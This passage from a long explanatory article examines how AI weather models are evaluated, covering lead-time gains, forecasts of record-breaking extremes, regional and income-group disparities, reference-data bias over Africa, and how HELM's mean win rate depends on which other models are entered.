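If A's error is 5% smaller, g is the time A's error takes to grow by a factor of 1/0.95, or about 5.3%. If that takes six hours, errors are growing by about 23% a day. Gupta and colleagues note that small errors in the atmosphere roughly double each day, and at that rate the same 5% reduction would be a gain of less than two hours. At long lead times, when errors have almost stopped growing, it could be a gain of days. A gain in hours is easy to understand, but it is of little use unless the developer also gives the lead time at which it applies.

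Six hours is a respectable gain. Rasp and colleagues cite a historical rate of progress of about one day per decade, at which six hours would take two and a half years, and WeatherNext 3 appeared a little over a year after WeatherNext 2. Changing the reference data can produce a larger difference, of 12 to 24 hours, but that is not a serious problem here because both models had the same operational analysis as their target.

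The reference matters more in the comparison with AIFS ENS, ECMWF's own AI ensemble. Rasp and colleagues ran the two systems on live data from 1 July to 11 August 2026. WeatherNext 3 was better on every quantity above the surface, by an average of about 10% in the first week of the forecast. They graded each system against its own starting data. Both sets of data came from the same ECMWF fields but were interpolated differently, and Rasp and colleagues found that this affected the scores meaningfully. Near the surface, they first graded both systems against WeatherNext 3's reference. Switching AIFS ENS to its own reference improved its scores substantially, though WeatherNext 3 still won most comparisons.

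Neither developer could have trained on the outcomes of a live test. But six weeks at two forecasts a day provides only 84 forecasts, all from one season. That is probably enough to establish a 10% lead, but not to rank the systems on rain, for which the results were noisy.

### Six-hour losses and weighting by use

WeatherNext 3 did worse than WeatherNext 2 on some quantities at a lead time of six hours, and occasionally at twelve. Rasp and colleagues say the cause needs more research, but argue that the six-hour losses matter little in practice. Global forecasts take about seven hours to arrive, so a forecast that starts at midnight reaches users at about 7 am, when its prediction for 6 am is already out of date.

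This is an argument for weighting targets by how much people use them. If uᵢ is the amount of use that target i gets, and wᵢ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the weighted share is

W_use = (u₁w₁ + … + u_K w_K) / (u₁ + … + u_K)

The six-hour targets should have a weight of zero for someone reading a published forecast, so the argument is correct for those readers. But weather centres use very short forecasts as an input to their next analysis, and anyone who wanted WeatherNext 3 for that purpose would care about the six-hour losses.

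The argument does not apply to the twelve-hour losses, because at 7 am the midnight forecast's prediction for noon is still five hours ahead. For a user at that time, the lead times labeled 7 to 12 hours on the scorecard cover the next five hours. Rasp and colleagues give a similar example in their rainfall tests, where a user who wants to know at 4 pm about the weather at 6 pm relies on a forecast with a nominal lead time of nine hours.

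If results are weighted by use, the weighting should apply to wins as well as losses. Any gains at six hours would also have to be discounted, and WeatherNext 3's largest improvements at stations and on rainfall are at early lead times. One rainfall test counts lead time from when a forecast becomes available, and it shows that issuing forecasts hourly instead of every six hours gains two to three hours. Counting lead time this way in every test would have been fairer than discounting one column of the scorecard.

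Half of the lead times in a 15-day forecast are more than a week ahead, when many people have less use for the details. GenCast won 76% of targets in the first 36 hours and 99.6% of later ones. Someone who gives the first 36 hours half the total weight would get a weighted share of 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 99.6%, or about 88%, instead of 97.2%. Different users would choose different weights, but a developer who wants to use a weighted share in a headline comparison should fix the weights before seeing which targets the model loses.

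## Record-breaking heat: when the rare targets matter most

The score for a target such as temperature three days ahead averages the error over every day of the test year, so the hottest day counts no more than a mild one. For a service that issues heat warnings, bad forecasts do most of their harm on a handful of days. A model could win every temperature target and still do worse than the competing forecast on those days, and its win share would not show this.

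*Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?* (Olivetti and Messori, 2024) was an early global comparison on extremes alone. It covered the most extreme 5% of temperatures and winds in 2020 and found that the best model changed with region, lead time and type of extreme. GraphCast beat HRES worldwide at most lead times, but HRES forecast heat better in North America and East Asia. Pangu-Weather beat HRES on heat one to three days ahead and lost to it at longer lead times.

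The top 5% still includes about 18 days a year, and the models were trained on decades of such days, so records are a harder test.

### HRES's lead on record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran the most comprehensive peer-reviewed test of how well models forecast record-breaking weather, in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fudan University's FuXi, three AI models that each make a single forecast. For each calendar month and each land grid cell outside Antarctica, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, roughly the models' training period. Any value beyond these in the test year counted as a record. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020.

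Over all days in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had a smaller RMSE than HRES on temperature at most lead times, and all three AI models did better on wind. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the smaller error at nearly every lead time, and its advantage was largest at the shortest ones. The pattern was the same in 2018.

Both results can be true because heat records are rare. The test covered about 179 million land temperatures, and only one in 1,100 was a heat record. If a model's squared error were ten times larger on heat records than elsewhere, its overall mean squared error would rise by less than 1%.

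The AI models also predicted too few records, and their temperatures were too low during record heat and too high during record cold. These temperature errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the old record, as though the forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a failure to extrapolate. Neural networks often do badly on cases unlike their training data, whereas the physical equations in HRES still apply in unprecedented heat.

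The main test used ERA5 to identify the records and grade the AI models, but graded HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis. This favoured HRES, because the operational analysis tended to show slightly milder heat and cold at the same places and times. The AI models also had an advantage, because they started from ERA5 and so had the benefit of later observations. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test using versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from the operational analysis, and graded all the models against that analysis. HRES won again. The new reference also changed which events counted as records, and the number of wind records in 2020 rose from 53,345 to 338,235.

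### Squared error and selection on observed extremes

In October 2026, Wessel and colleagues replied that much of HRES's apparent advantage comes from the design of such tests. They argue that an AI model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose the old record is 38°C, and each of many similar summer days has a 10% chance of 40°C and a 90% chance of 34°C. The forecast with the lowest mean squared error is 34.6°C every day. It never predicts a record, although a tenth of the days exceed 38°C, because a single temperature can't convey a 10% risk. HRES is one simulation of what the atmosphere might do, so it can predict 40°C.

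A test that scores only the days on which a record occurred ignores false alarms. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, because a forecaster can score better by predicting extremes more often than the evidence justifies. In the example, someone who predicts 40°C every day gets a perfect score on the record days.

The Brier score avoids this problem. If p is the forecast probability of a record, and o is 1 when a record occurs and 0 when it doesn't, the score for one day is

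Brier score = (p − o)²

The evaluator averages it over all days, and lower is better. A single-valued forecast has a p of either 0 or 1.

| Forecast | RMSE, all days | RMSE, record days | Brier score, all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34.6°C every day (the mean) | 1.8°C | 5.4°C | 0.10 |
| 40°C every day | 5.7°C | 0°C | 0.90 |
| One random simulation each day | 2.5°C | 5.7°C | 0.18 |
| 10% chance of 40°C, 90% chance of 34°C | 1.8°C (its mean) | 5.4°C (its mean) | 0.09 |

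The third row is a problem for the reply. A random simulation has a larger error than the mean even on record days, because it usually puts its 40°C on the wrong day. Muted extremes can therefore explain why AI models predict too few records, but not, by themselves, why HRES had smaller errors on those records. Either HRES forecast temperatures that were too high, or it benefited from the reference data, or the AI forecasts fell short of the best available mean, as Zhang and colleagues believe. Muting should also matter most at long lead times, when the possible outcomes are far apart, yet HRES had its largest advantage at short ones.

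Wessel and colleagues' own data suggest that something besides muting contributed. For record heat in 2022, HRES forecast higher temperatures than the ENS ensemble average in more than 80% of cases. A randomly chosen ensemble member would do so only about half the time.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two tests that address the objection about selection. In the first, they scored the cases in which both HRES and GraphCast predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES again had smaller errors, though on far fewer cases. In the second, they compared the models' precision (the share of predicted records that occur) and recall (the share of actual records that a model predicts) over a range of warning thresholds. HRES also beat GraphCast on this test, which penalises false alarms.

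### Missed records and false alarms

Zhang and three statisticians who had questioned the result then wrote a follow-up, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, which compares HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora on records in 2022. The team started every system from the operational analysis and graded them all against it, which they concede may slightly favour HRES. HRES again had the smallest errors on observed records at almost every lead time. But at longer lead times, HRES did worst of the four on a version of squared error that covers all days and focuses on values beyond the old record.

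The team's published rates, pooled over lead times from one to ten days, give the following results for every 100 heat records that occurred.

| Model | Records predicted | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES predicted about 50% more heat records than occurred, so scoring only the observed records favored it. It predicted about the right number of cold and wind records, so overprediction can't explain its advantage there.

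Which model is better depends on how much harm a missed record does compared with a false alarm. HRES predicts 23 more of the 100 heat records than GraphCast but gives 69 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a missed record does more than about three times as much harm as a false alarm. For wind records, the threshold is about 1.5 times. On these figures, a city deciding whether to open cooling centres would probably choose HRES, while a factory deciding whether to shut down for the day might not. The 2026 review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* cites a similar result for AIFS, ECMWF's AI model. HRES was more valuable where protection is cheap relative to the losses, and AIFS was more valuable where protection is expensive.

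The score on which HRES came last also weights some errors more heavily than others. It penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss when both are equally far from the threshold. Most heat-warning services would want misses to be penalised more heavily than false alarms.

### The threshold-weighted CRPS

The Brier score treats a record broken by a tenth of a degree like one broken by five degrees. The threshold-weighted CRPS also takes account of how hot it gets. It is the ordinary CRPS restricted to temperatures above a threshold t:

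twCRPS = ∫ₜ^∞ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability of a temperature at or below z, and y is the observed temperature. 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y is at or below z and 0 otherwise. An evaluator can get the same result by replacing every forecast and observed temperature below t with t, then calculating the ordinary CRPS.

With t at the old record, the difference between 20°C and 30°C no longer affects the score. Every day still counts, because a forecast that puts probability above t gets a worse score if no record occurs. In the earlier example, predicting 40°C every day scores 1.8, predicting 34°C every day scores 0.20, and the forecast with the correct probabilities scores 0.18. The evaluator sets t from past data, so the outcomes don't determine which days are scored.

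The score can also show how useful a single-valued forecast would be to someone who knows its usual errors. If GraphCast usually forecasts temperatures a degree too low before record heat, a forecaster can lower the warning threshold by a degree. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well each model could perform with such corrections. It used a method from *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025), which turns each single forecast into a probability distribution based on what happened after similar forecasts. With ERA5 as the reference, the corrected GraphCast beat the corrected HRES on monthly records in 2020 for every quantity, type of record and lead time.

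When the follow-up study applied the same method to 2022, HRES did best at short lead times but had no consistent advantage at longer ones. So at most lead times, GraphCast's forecasts seem to contain at least as much information about coming records as HRES's, even though they rarely predict one outright. This is only potential skill, because Biegert and colleagues fit the correction to the same year that they score. A working forecaster has to fit it to past years, which contain few comparable records.

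### Probabilistic AI models against the European ensemble

Wessel and colleagues tested the ensembles from their 2022 temperature comparison, which avoided comparing a mean with a single simulation. The ensembles were WeatherNext 2, the operational version of GenCast (which they call WeatherGen), and ENS with and without statistical correction. The forecasts ran up to five days ahead. A heat record was any temperature above the 1979–2017 ERA5 maximum for that grid cell, month and hour.

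They report Brier skill, the percentage by which a system's Brier score improves on ENS's. The first column below is for forecasts three days ahead, and the ranges in the second cover all lead times. The third is the number of records that occurred divided by the number the forecast probabilities implied, so 1 is ideal.

| System | Brier skill on records | Records hotter than every ensemble member | Observed / forecast records |
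|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Corrected ENS | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | about 0.97 |

The uncorrected ENS was badly overconfident. Heat records occurred 48% more often than its probabilities implied, and about two in five were hotter than any of its 50 members predicted. London set one such record on 19 July 2022. Even 36 and 12 hours ahead, every ENS member was too cool, while the AI ensembles, especially GenCast's, gave the eventual temperature a substantial probability. The AI models weren't always closer that day, since they initially overestimated the heat in Brussels.

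The corrected ENS matches the AI models on the share of records hotter than every member. It nearly matches them on the RMSE of the ensemble average on records, which was 1.4–2.9°C for these three systems and 2.8–4.1°C for the uncorrected ENS. But both measures include only records that occurred, so they favour forecasts that run high. The corrected ENS does run high, as its probabilities implied about 39% more records than occurred. The reply's most striking comparison, 39–45% against 9–17%, therefore has the same weakness that the reply criticises in earlier work.

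The AI models keep a clear advantage on the Brier score, which does not have this weakness. On records, WeatherNext 2 scores about 12% better than the corrected ENS, and GenCast about 8% better. Results are similar on the threshold-weighted CRPS. For records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improves on the uncorrected ENS by 22–24%, GenCast by 20% and the correction alone by 11–12%.

The choice of reference matters even more for records than for ordinary temperatures. In 2022 the operational analysis contained 795,818 record cases and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. With ERA5 as the reference, ENS had a better Brier score on records three days ahead, but the AI models did better at three and a half days. Most of the AI models' deficit came from records that appeared only in the operational analysis. The models assigned high probabilities to these records, which counted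 as hits against the operational analysis but as false alarms against ERA5.

The AI models again did better than ENS at weather stations, but about half of the heat records there (50–52%) were still hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for ENS. Some of these misses are unavoidable because a station measures one spot, while a forecast covers a grid cell many kilometres wide. But people experience heat locally, so the lower miss rates on gridded data could make a warning service too confident.

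### The count of 420 significant wins

Wessel and colleagues summarize their tests with a win count. They compared every combination of model, score, threshold and lead time with the uncorrected ENS and found a significant improvement in all 420. They corrected for the number of tests, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

But the count overstates the breadth of the evidence. It appears to include the corrected ENS as a third model, because the same paper gives 280 combinations for the two AI models alone. If so, 140 of the 420 wins belong to a physics-based ensemble. The thresholds also overlap, since a record-breaking temperature is also in the top 1% and the top 10%. All 420 tests concern heat over land in 2022, graded against the operational analysis. Testing cold, wind or rain could have added hundreds more results, which might not all have been wins.

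The corrected ENS is the stronger baseline, so the count against it is more useful. The AI models were significantly better in 279 of 280 combinations. The exception was GenCast at the lowest threshold in forecasts 12 hours ahead.

### The state of the dispute

The results of the two main papers are mostly compatible, although their titles contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues tested older, single-forecast AI models against HRES, while Wessel and colleagues tested newer AI ensembles against ENS. Zhang's team expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same historical data, and was still evaluating them in May 2026. For heat in 2022, the AI ensembles kept their advantage despite any such trouble. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out a problem with extrapolation.

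A local record may have precedents elsewhere in a global model's training data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* describes the 2024 floods in Dubai, where rainfall was roughly twice the regional maximum in the training data. GraphCast and AIFS predicted the rainfall up to eight days ahead, apparently because they had trained on similar storms from other regions. But when researchers removed strong tropical cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, another AI model, it predicted Category 5 storms poorly. An event with no counterpart anywhere in the data is therefore a harder test than most of the records in these studies.

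The review, published in November 2026, still concludes that physics-based models do better on records. It covers 73 peer-reviewed papers, but only a few deal with records, and nearly all of those use single-forecast models. It also leaves out preprints, including the one by Wessel and colleagues, so its conclusion applies mainly to the older, single-forecast AI models. The best current evidence favours AI ensembles on record heat, but there are few independent tests on record cold and wind.

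The review recommends reporting results separately by how rare the event is. That would help, because no overall score can reveal a weakness that affects one case in 1,100. But a separate figure for extremes can mislead just as badly if it leaves out the false alarms. Evaluators should fix the threshold from past data, score all days, and publish the misses and the false alarms, so that users can decide how much each kind of error matters to them.

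Even then, rarity is only a rough guide to how much a target matters. Both studies define records month by month, so an unusually warm January in Siberia counts as record heat. Both also weight cases by land area, not population, so neither can show which model would save more lives.

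## Forecast skill by country and region, where observations are sparse

A global target is a single number for the whole planet that weights places by area, not population. Oceans cover about 70% of the Earth, so they get about 70% of the weight, and a square kilometre of the Southern Ocean counts as much as a square kilometre of Lagos.

### Area and population weighting

Suppose that model A is better than model B over the ocean and thinly populated land, but worse where most people live.

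| Region | Share of area | Share of people | B's mean squared error | A's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean | 70% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Thinly populated land | 25% | 20% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Densely populated land | 5% | 80% | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Average weighted by area | | | 1.00 | 0.915 |
| Average weighted by population | | | 1.00 | 1.14 |

A's RMSE is 4% lower than B's with area weighting and 7% higher with population weighting. If the same pattern held for every target, A would win 100% of targets with area weighting and 0% with population weighting.

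Weighting scores by population could favor AI models. *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which ECMWF's AIFS improved on HRES most in wealthier and more densely populated regions. Population weights would probably increase AIFS's margin in that comparison, but they would hide how much less other regions gained. India and China alone would have over a third of the weight. Any single average can hide a country with poor forecasts, so it is safer to report countries separately.

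### Errors by country and income group

*SAFE* (Masi and Balestriero, 2025) presents a software package for scoring forecasts by region and other groupings. It sorts grid points into 231 territories (mostly countries), 23 United Nations subregions, the World Bank's four income groups, and land or water. Masi and Balestriero used it to score 2020 forecasts from six AI models, including GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, against ERA5. They scored temperature about 1.5 km up and the pressure pattern about 5.5 km up, at lead times of up to ten days.

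They measure disparity by the largest difference in RMSE between any two groups and by the variance of RMSE across all groups. Both would be zero for a model with the same RMSE in every group. The largest differences in GraphCast's temperature RMSE were as follows.

| Lead time | Between territories | Between subregions | Between income groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.53°C | 0.25°C | 0.06°C |
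| 3 days | 1.07°C | 0.56°C | 0.21°C |
| 7 days | 2.86°C | 2.49°C | 1.37°C |
| 10 days | 4.51°C | 4.08°C | 2.06°C |

The gaps widened quickly after about three days for all six models. The variance followed a similar pattern. For GraphCast's temperature forecasts, the standard deviation of RMSE across territories rose from 0.2°C at three days to 1.4°C at ten. The largest difference between groups tends to be bigger when there are more groups, since 231 territories include more extreme cases than four income groups. But the gaps still widened when Masi and Balestriero removed outliers.

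The difference between land and water was much smaller, at most about 0.13°C for temperature in any model. For temperature at least, the ocean's large weight in the global average matters less than the differences between countries.

At 12 hours, four of the six AI weather models did worst in low-income countries, though the gaps were less than a tenth of a degree. Surprisingly, by 48 hours all six had larger errors in richer countries, and this gap kept growing with lead time. Taken at face value, these results mean the models forecast better for poorer countries at longer lead times.

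### Raw error and skill in the tropics

Many poorer countries are in the tropics, where temperature and pressure vary little from day to day. A forecast there can have a small error without containing much information. Forecasters usually allow for this by comparing the forecast with a simple baseline, such as the long-term average for the time of year (the climatology):

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of the baseline)

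Suppose temperature typically differs from its seasonal average by 5°C in a temperate country and by 1.5°C in a tropical one. A model with errors of 3°C in the first and 1.2°C in the second looks better in the tropical country, but its skill there is only 20%, compared with 40% in the temperate country.

Differences in variability can also explain why the gaps widen. Errors stop growing once a forecast is no better than a guess. If σ is the standard deviation of the weather around its average, a forecast that always gives the average has an RMSE of σ, and a forecast of realistic but unrelated weather has an RMSE of √2σ, or about 1.4σ. Because σ is small in the tropics, errors there level off at a low value, while errors elsewhere can keep growing for days.

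The same arithmetic casts doubt on the ranking of models. FuXi had the smallest gaps at lead times of about a week or more, and Masi and Balestriero call it the most fair. Going from realistic forecasts to completely smooth ones would shrink every long-range gap by 29%. FuXi's temperature gap between income groups at ten days was 23% smaller than GraphCast's, which may only mean that its forecasts are smoother. A model could reach a perfect score of zero by making its tropical forecasts worse.

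Masi and Balestriero chose raw RMSE because it is the most widely reported measure and resembles what the models learn to minimise. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* provides a partial check by measuring skill relative to climatology. For both AI and physical models, skill was lower in the tropics than in the middle latitudes at short lead times, but the order reversed at about five to seven days. If latitude explains most of the income pattern, then forecasts from two to about five days ahead have smaller errors in poorer countries but are probably less skilful there. At longer lead times, the smaller errors may partly reflect greater skill.

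The baseline has to be local, because with a single worldwide baseline a model would get credit for skill by merely predicting that Norway is colder than Niger. Latitude is also an imperfect stand-in for income. SAFE averages by area within each income group, so the far north of Canada has more weight in the high-income figure than Germany and Japan combined.

Other evidence contradicts SAFE more directly. Linsenmeier and Shrader, cited by Mozaffari and colleagues, found that temperature forecasts seven days ahead in high-income countries are more accurate than forecasts one day ahead in low-income ones. The disagreement could come from different accuracy measures, forecasts or reference data. The reference data are especially suspect because ERA5 is least reliable where observations are sparse.

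### ERA5 as a reference where observations are scarce

Observations largely determine ERA5's values where they are plentiful, but the values depend much more on ERA5's physical model where observations are scarce. The finished map looks equally complete everywhere.

Mozaffari and colleagues note that ERA5 agrees less well with observations in South America, Central Africa and Southeast Asia than elsewhere, and has systematic temperature errors in the Ethiopian highlands. They also note that its fixed land-use maps leave out deforestation in the Amazon, so it underestimates climate trends that ground stations record there.

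A faulty reference can make a forecast look better or worse than it is. Let a be the forecast's true RMSE, r the reference's, and c the correlation between their errors. If neither has a consistent bias, the RMSE that the evaluator measures is

measured RMSE = √(a² + r² − 2 × c × a × r)

Suppose a forecast has a true error of 2°C and the reference used to score it has an error of 1.5°C. The measured error is 2.5°C if the two errors are unrelated, but only 1.2°C if their correlation is 0.8. The models in SAFE all trained on ERA5, so they probably share some of its errors, and their measured errors in poorly observed countries may be too small. That would contribute to the income pattern.

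Shared errors can also favour physical models, since ECMWF makes its analyses with the same physical model that produces its forecasts. *AIFS* (2024) compared an early version of AIFS with ECMWF's physical model. One day ahead, AIFS did worse than the physical model when scored against an analysis, but not when scored against weather balloon measurements. For temperature at 100 hPa in the northern middle and high latitudes, switching from the analysis to the balloon measurements turned an apparent loss for AIFS into an apparent win.

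Mozaffari and colleagues also argue that training neglects poorly observed regions because well-observed ones have more influence on how the model learns. This applies to models that learn directly from weather stations, but it is doubtful for models that train on a complete grid. GraphCast's training, for example, weights each grid point by area, so the Congo Basin counts as much as an equally large part of Europe. The more serious problem there is that the ERA5 values for the Congo Basin may be wrong.

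### WeatherNext 3's stations and pseudo-stations

WeatherNext 3 made large gains at weather stations. Rasp and colleagues trained its station forecasts on about 5,000 airport stations, about 15,000 other stations mainly in Europe and North America, and about 3,000 ship and buoy reports an hour. The training averages over the available reports, so places with dense networks have the most influence.

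The developers noticed strong biases where stations were scarce, including the Andes, the Himalayas and some high-latitude oceans. To reduce them, they added "pseudo-stations" to the training data. For each hour, they picked 2,000 random locations and filled in values from ERA5 or ECMWF's operational data. They report that this greatly reduced the biases without worsening forecasts at stations held out of training.

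This repair seems sensible, but it makes the model depend on gridded data where those data are least reliable. The developers also removed training observations that differed from ERA5 by more than 5°C. This filter removes bad readings from broken thermometers, but it could also discard correct readings from a mountain valley where ERA5 is badly wrong.

The station test is a poor guide to how well the repair worked. The developers chose the test stations at random from the same uneven network, and 5% of 5,000 airport stations is only about 250 for the whole world. A test on randomly chosen stations measures how well the model fills in gaps between existing stations. To test it where stations are scarce, the developers could have withheld every station in one country or mountain range. They did not filter the test observations against ERA5, so the test at least includes readings that contradict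 ERA5.

Rainfall forecasting has a similar problem, since weather radar is scarce in much of the Global South. *An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* (2025) describes Google's Global MetNet, which makes short-range rainfall forecasts without needing radar. At most lead times and rainfall rates, it was at least as accurate in the Global South as HRES was in the Global North. This is a valuable improvement, but the comparison is between a new model in one region and an older model in another, so it doesn't show that Global MetNet works equally well in both. The forecasts were checked against radar, so the evidence from the Global South comes from the places that have it.

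### AI rainfall forecasts over Africa

The GraphCast, GenCast and WeatherNext 2 scorecards leave out rainfall, so their win shares don't directly measure skill at one of the most important forecasts for African farmers. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow and colleagues, 2026) tested all three models against ENS over Africa. Google.org funded the work but, according to the paper, had no role in the design or analysis.

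The team applied the same statistical correction to every model. They used the method that Biegert and colleagues applied to records, but scored it on years they had not used to fit it. They then calculated the CRPS against IMERG, RFEv2 and CHIRPS, three rainfall datasets that combine satellite and rain gauge data. Africa's gauge network is sparse and shrinking, so none of the three is reliable enough to use alone.

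Nath and colleagues also separated wet areas from dry ones. They counted a grid cell as wet in a given month if its long-term average was at least 1 mm of rain a day.

| Reference | All areas | Wet areas | Dry areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMERG | AI models better than ENS | AI models better | Little difference |
| RFEv2 | No significant difference | AI models better, by about half as much | Little difference |
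| CHIRPS | All but GraphCast worse than climatology | AI models better, by about half as much | All models worse than climatology |

An evaluator who used only the first column would get three different answers. The results for wet areas are consistent, and those areas matter more for farming and floods. The odd CHIRPS results in dry areas may come from the dataset itself, which always reports zero rain where the long-term average is zero. That would favor GraphCast, which makes a single forecast and so predicts "no rain" more readily.

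The headline result is a median improvement of about 5% over ENS for both GraphCast and WeatherNext 2, counting only grid cells where the difference was statistically significant at the 10% level. For WeatherNext 2, more than half the cells usually met that threshold when IMERG was the reference, but only about a quarter or fewer did with CHIRPS. Small differences rarely reach significance, so leaving out the cells that fell short probably exaggerates the typical gain.

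The gains vary widely by place and season, with IMERG as the reference:

- In the Congo Basin, they were about 3–5% in every season.
- In eastern and southern Africa, they reached 7–10% outside the June to September season.
- Around Cameroon and Gabon, they exceeded 15% one day ahead in June to September, but fell to 2–5% at longer lead times.
- In the wet parts of land above 2,000 metres, there was no meaningful difference. With RFEv2 as the reference, ENS was slightly ahead at lead times of less than a week.

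June to September was also the hardest season to forecast. In wet areas, ENS was no better than climatology after five to seven days, and the AI models were no better after about seven days when scored against two of the three references. Beyond those lead times, a win over ENS is of little use because the long-term average would be just as accurate.

Nath and colleagues argue that global evaluation alone cannot show how useful these models are in Africa, because the models were trained on ERA5, whose African rainfall is biased, and because a grid of about 25 km is too coarse for the storms that bring much of the rain. Their results mostly support this. A reader could have correctly inferred from global scores that the AI models do better across most of the continent, but not how much better, or that the lead disappears in the highlands. The study does not test extreme rainfall separately,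 so the models' skill at forecasting it remains an important open question.

### Experiments that remove observations

If AI models depended more on observations than physical models do, a global win share would exaggerate their value in poorly observed countries. Nath and colleagues write that there is growing evidence that AI models lose skill at least as steeply as physical models when observations are reduced, but they cite no study for this. The most direct test is to remove some observations and measure how much worse the forecasts get.

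Gupta and colleagues removed one class of processed observations, known as Level 2 products, from their AI analysis system, and the resulting forecasts lost about three to six hours of lead time. Retraining the system to work without these products recovered much of the lost skill. A sudden loss of data may therefore do more harm than a permanent shortage that the model has been trained to handle.

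*FuXiWeather2* (2026) withheld satellite instruments from another AI system that produces analyses. Removing any of them generally increased the analysis error.

*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, 2026) studies Aardvark Weather, an AI model that forecasts directly from observations. The paper turns the model's single forecast into an ensemble and measures how much of the spread between members comes from the observations. Withholding the most influential satellite instrument raised that part of the spread by 66–84% in forecasts one to four days ahead, but it was a small part of the total, which changed by no more than 4%. The experiment did not measure accuracy, but if the forecasts did become noticeably worse, the ensemble's total spread hardly reflected it.

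None of these experiments included a physical model. Geer's satellite test of ECMWF's physical system is not a fair comparison, because he removed only one of seven similar instruments and the other six could make up for the missing data. A proper test would withhold the same observations over one region, produce a new analysis, and start an AI model and a physical model from it. Both would start with the same errors, so the test would show in which model those errors grow faster. Until someone does this, the claim that AI forecasts degrade at least as much as physical ones is plausible but unproven.

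### Sixty stations in West Africa

Almeida and colleagues also show how little ground-based data there is to settle such questions. They compared the average of their new ensemble with the original Aardvark forecast at weather stations. Across all stations, the ensemble average had temperature errors 5–9% smaller from day 4 to day 10 and wind speed errors 10–17% smaller at every lead time. The regional results were less consistent.

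| Region | Stations | Temperature error | Wind speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contiguous United States | Dense network | 2–12% smaller | 13–18% smaller |
| Europe | Dense network | Smaller from day 3 | Up to 6% larger on days 1–3, smaller from day 6 |
| West Africa | About 60 | No clear difference at most lead times | 8–16% smaller |
| Pacific | About 30 | Up to 13% larger on days 2–4 | Up to 11% larger at most lead times to day 6 |

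The losses in the Pacific do not show in the overall average, because so few of the stations are there.

The ensemble did better on a measure of economic value, the share of the savings from a perfect forecast that a user would get by acting on the model's forecast. It was significantly more valuable than the original in 132 of 176 combinations of region, variable, type of event and lead time, and significantly less valuable in seven. Each region supplies 44 of the combinations, a quarter of the total. Counting by region makes the Pacific visible, but it also gives the 30 or so stations there as much influence on the result as the whole European network.

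The confidence intervals are wider in West Africa and the Pacific, as expected, but they still understate the uncertainty about each region as a whole. Almeida and colleagues average the results from a region's stations, then calculate how much that average varies between forecast dates. Their intervals therefore account for changes in the weather but not for how the result might differ with other stations.

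That second uncertainty can be large. Suppose the margin between two models varies from station to station with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 1,500 independent stations, the average margin has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.8 points. The interval widens to ±3.8 points with 60 stations and ±5.4 with 30. Neighbouring stations often have similar errors, so they give less information than independent ones. With a correlation of even 0.05 between every pair, 60 stations would give only as much information as about 15 independent ones, and the interval would widen to ±7.5 points. A real improvement of 5% across West Africa could then easily look like no improvement or a small loss.

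## HELM's mean win rate and its dependence on the other models entered

Each weather comparison in the earlier sections was against one named opponent. Language-model leaderboards usually list dozens of models, and some score each model by how often it beats the others. On those leaderboards, a model's score depends on which other models are listed.

The best-known example is HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) launched in 2022. Liang and colleagues built it to make language models more transparent, and it runs every model on the same broad set of tests. Its original ranking covered 16 core benchmarks, called scenarios. Each scenario has its own scoring rule, and counting wins avoids the need to put the scores on a common scale. According to the project's documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language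 Models (HELM)*, HELM has been in maintenance mode since 1 June 2026.

With M models and K benchmarks, a model's score is

mean win rate = (1/K) × [b₁/(M − 1) + … + b_K/(M − 1)]

where b₁ is the number of other models it beats on the first benchmark, and so on. A rate of 0.9 against 29 other models means that it beats about 26 of them on a typical benchmark.

### A reversal on three benchmarks

Suppose model A scores 71, 71 and 50 on three benchmarks and model B scores 70, 70 and 80. A wins two of the three, so its mean win rate is 0.67 and B's is 0.33.

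Now someone enters three weaker models that score 60 on every benchmark. A beats all four of its rivals on the first two benchmarks and none on the third, so its mean win rate stays at 0.67. B beats three of its four rivals on the first two benchmarks and all four on the third, so its mean win rate rises to (0.75 + 0.75 + 1) / 3, or 0.83. B now leads, although neither model's scores have changed.

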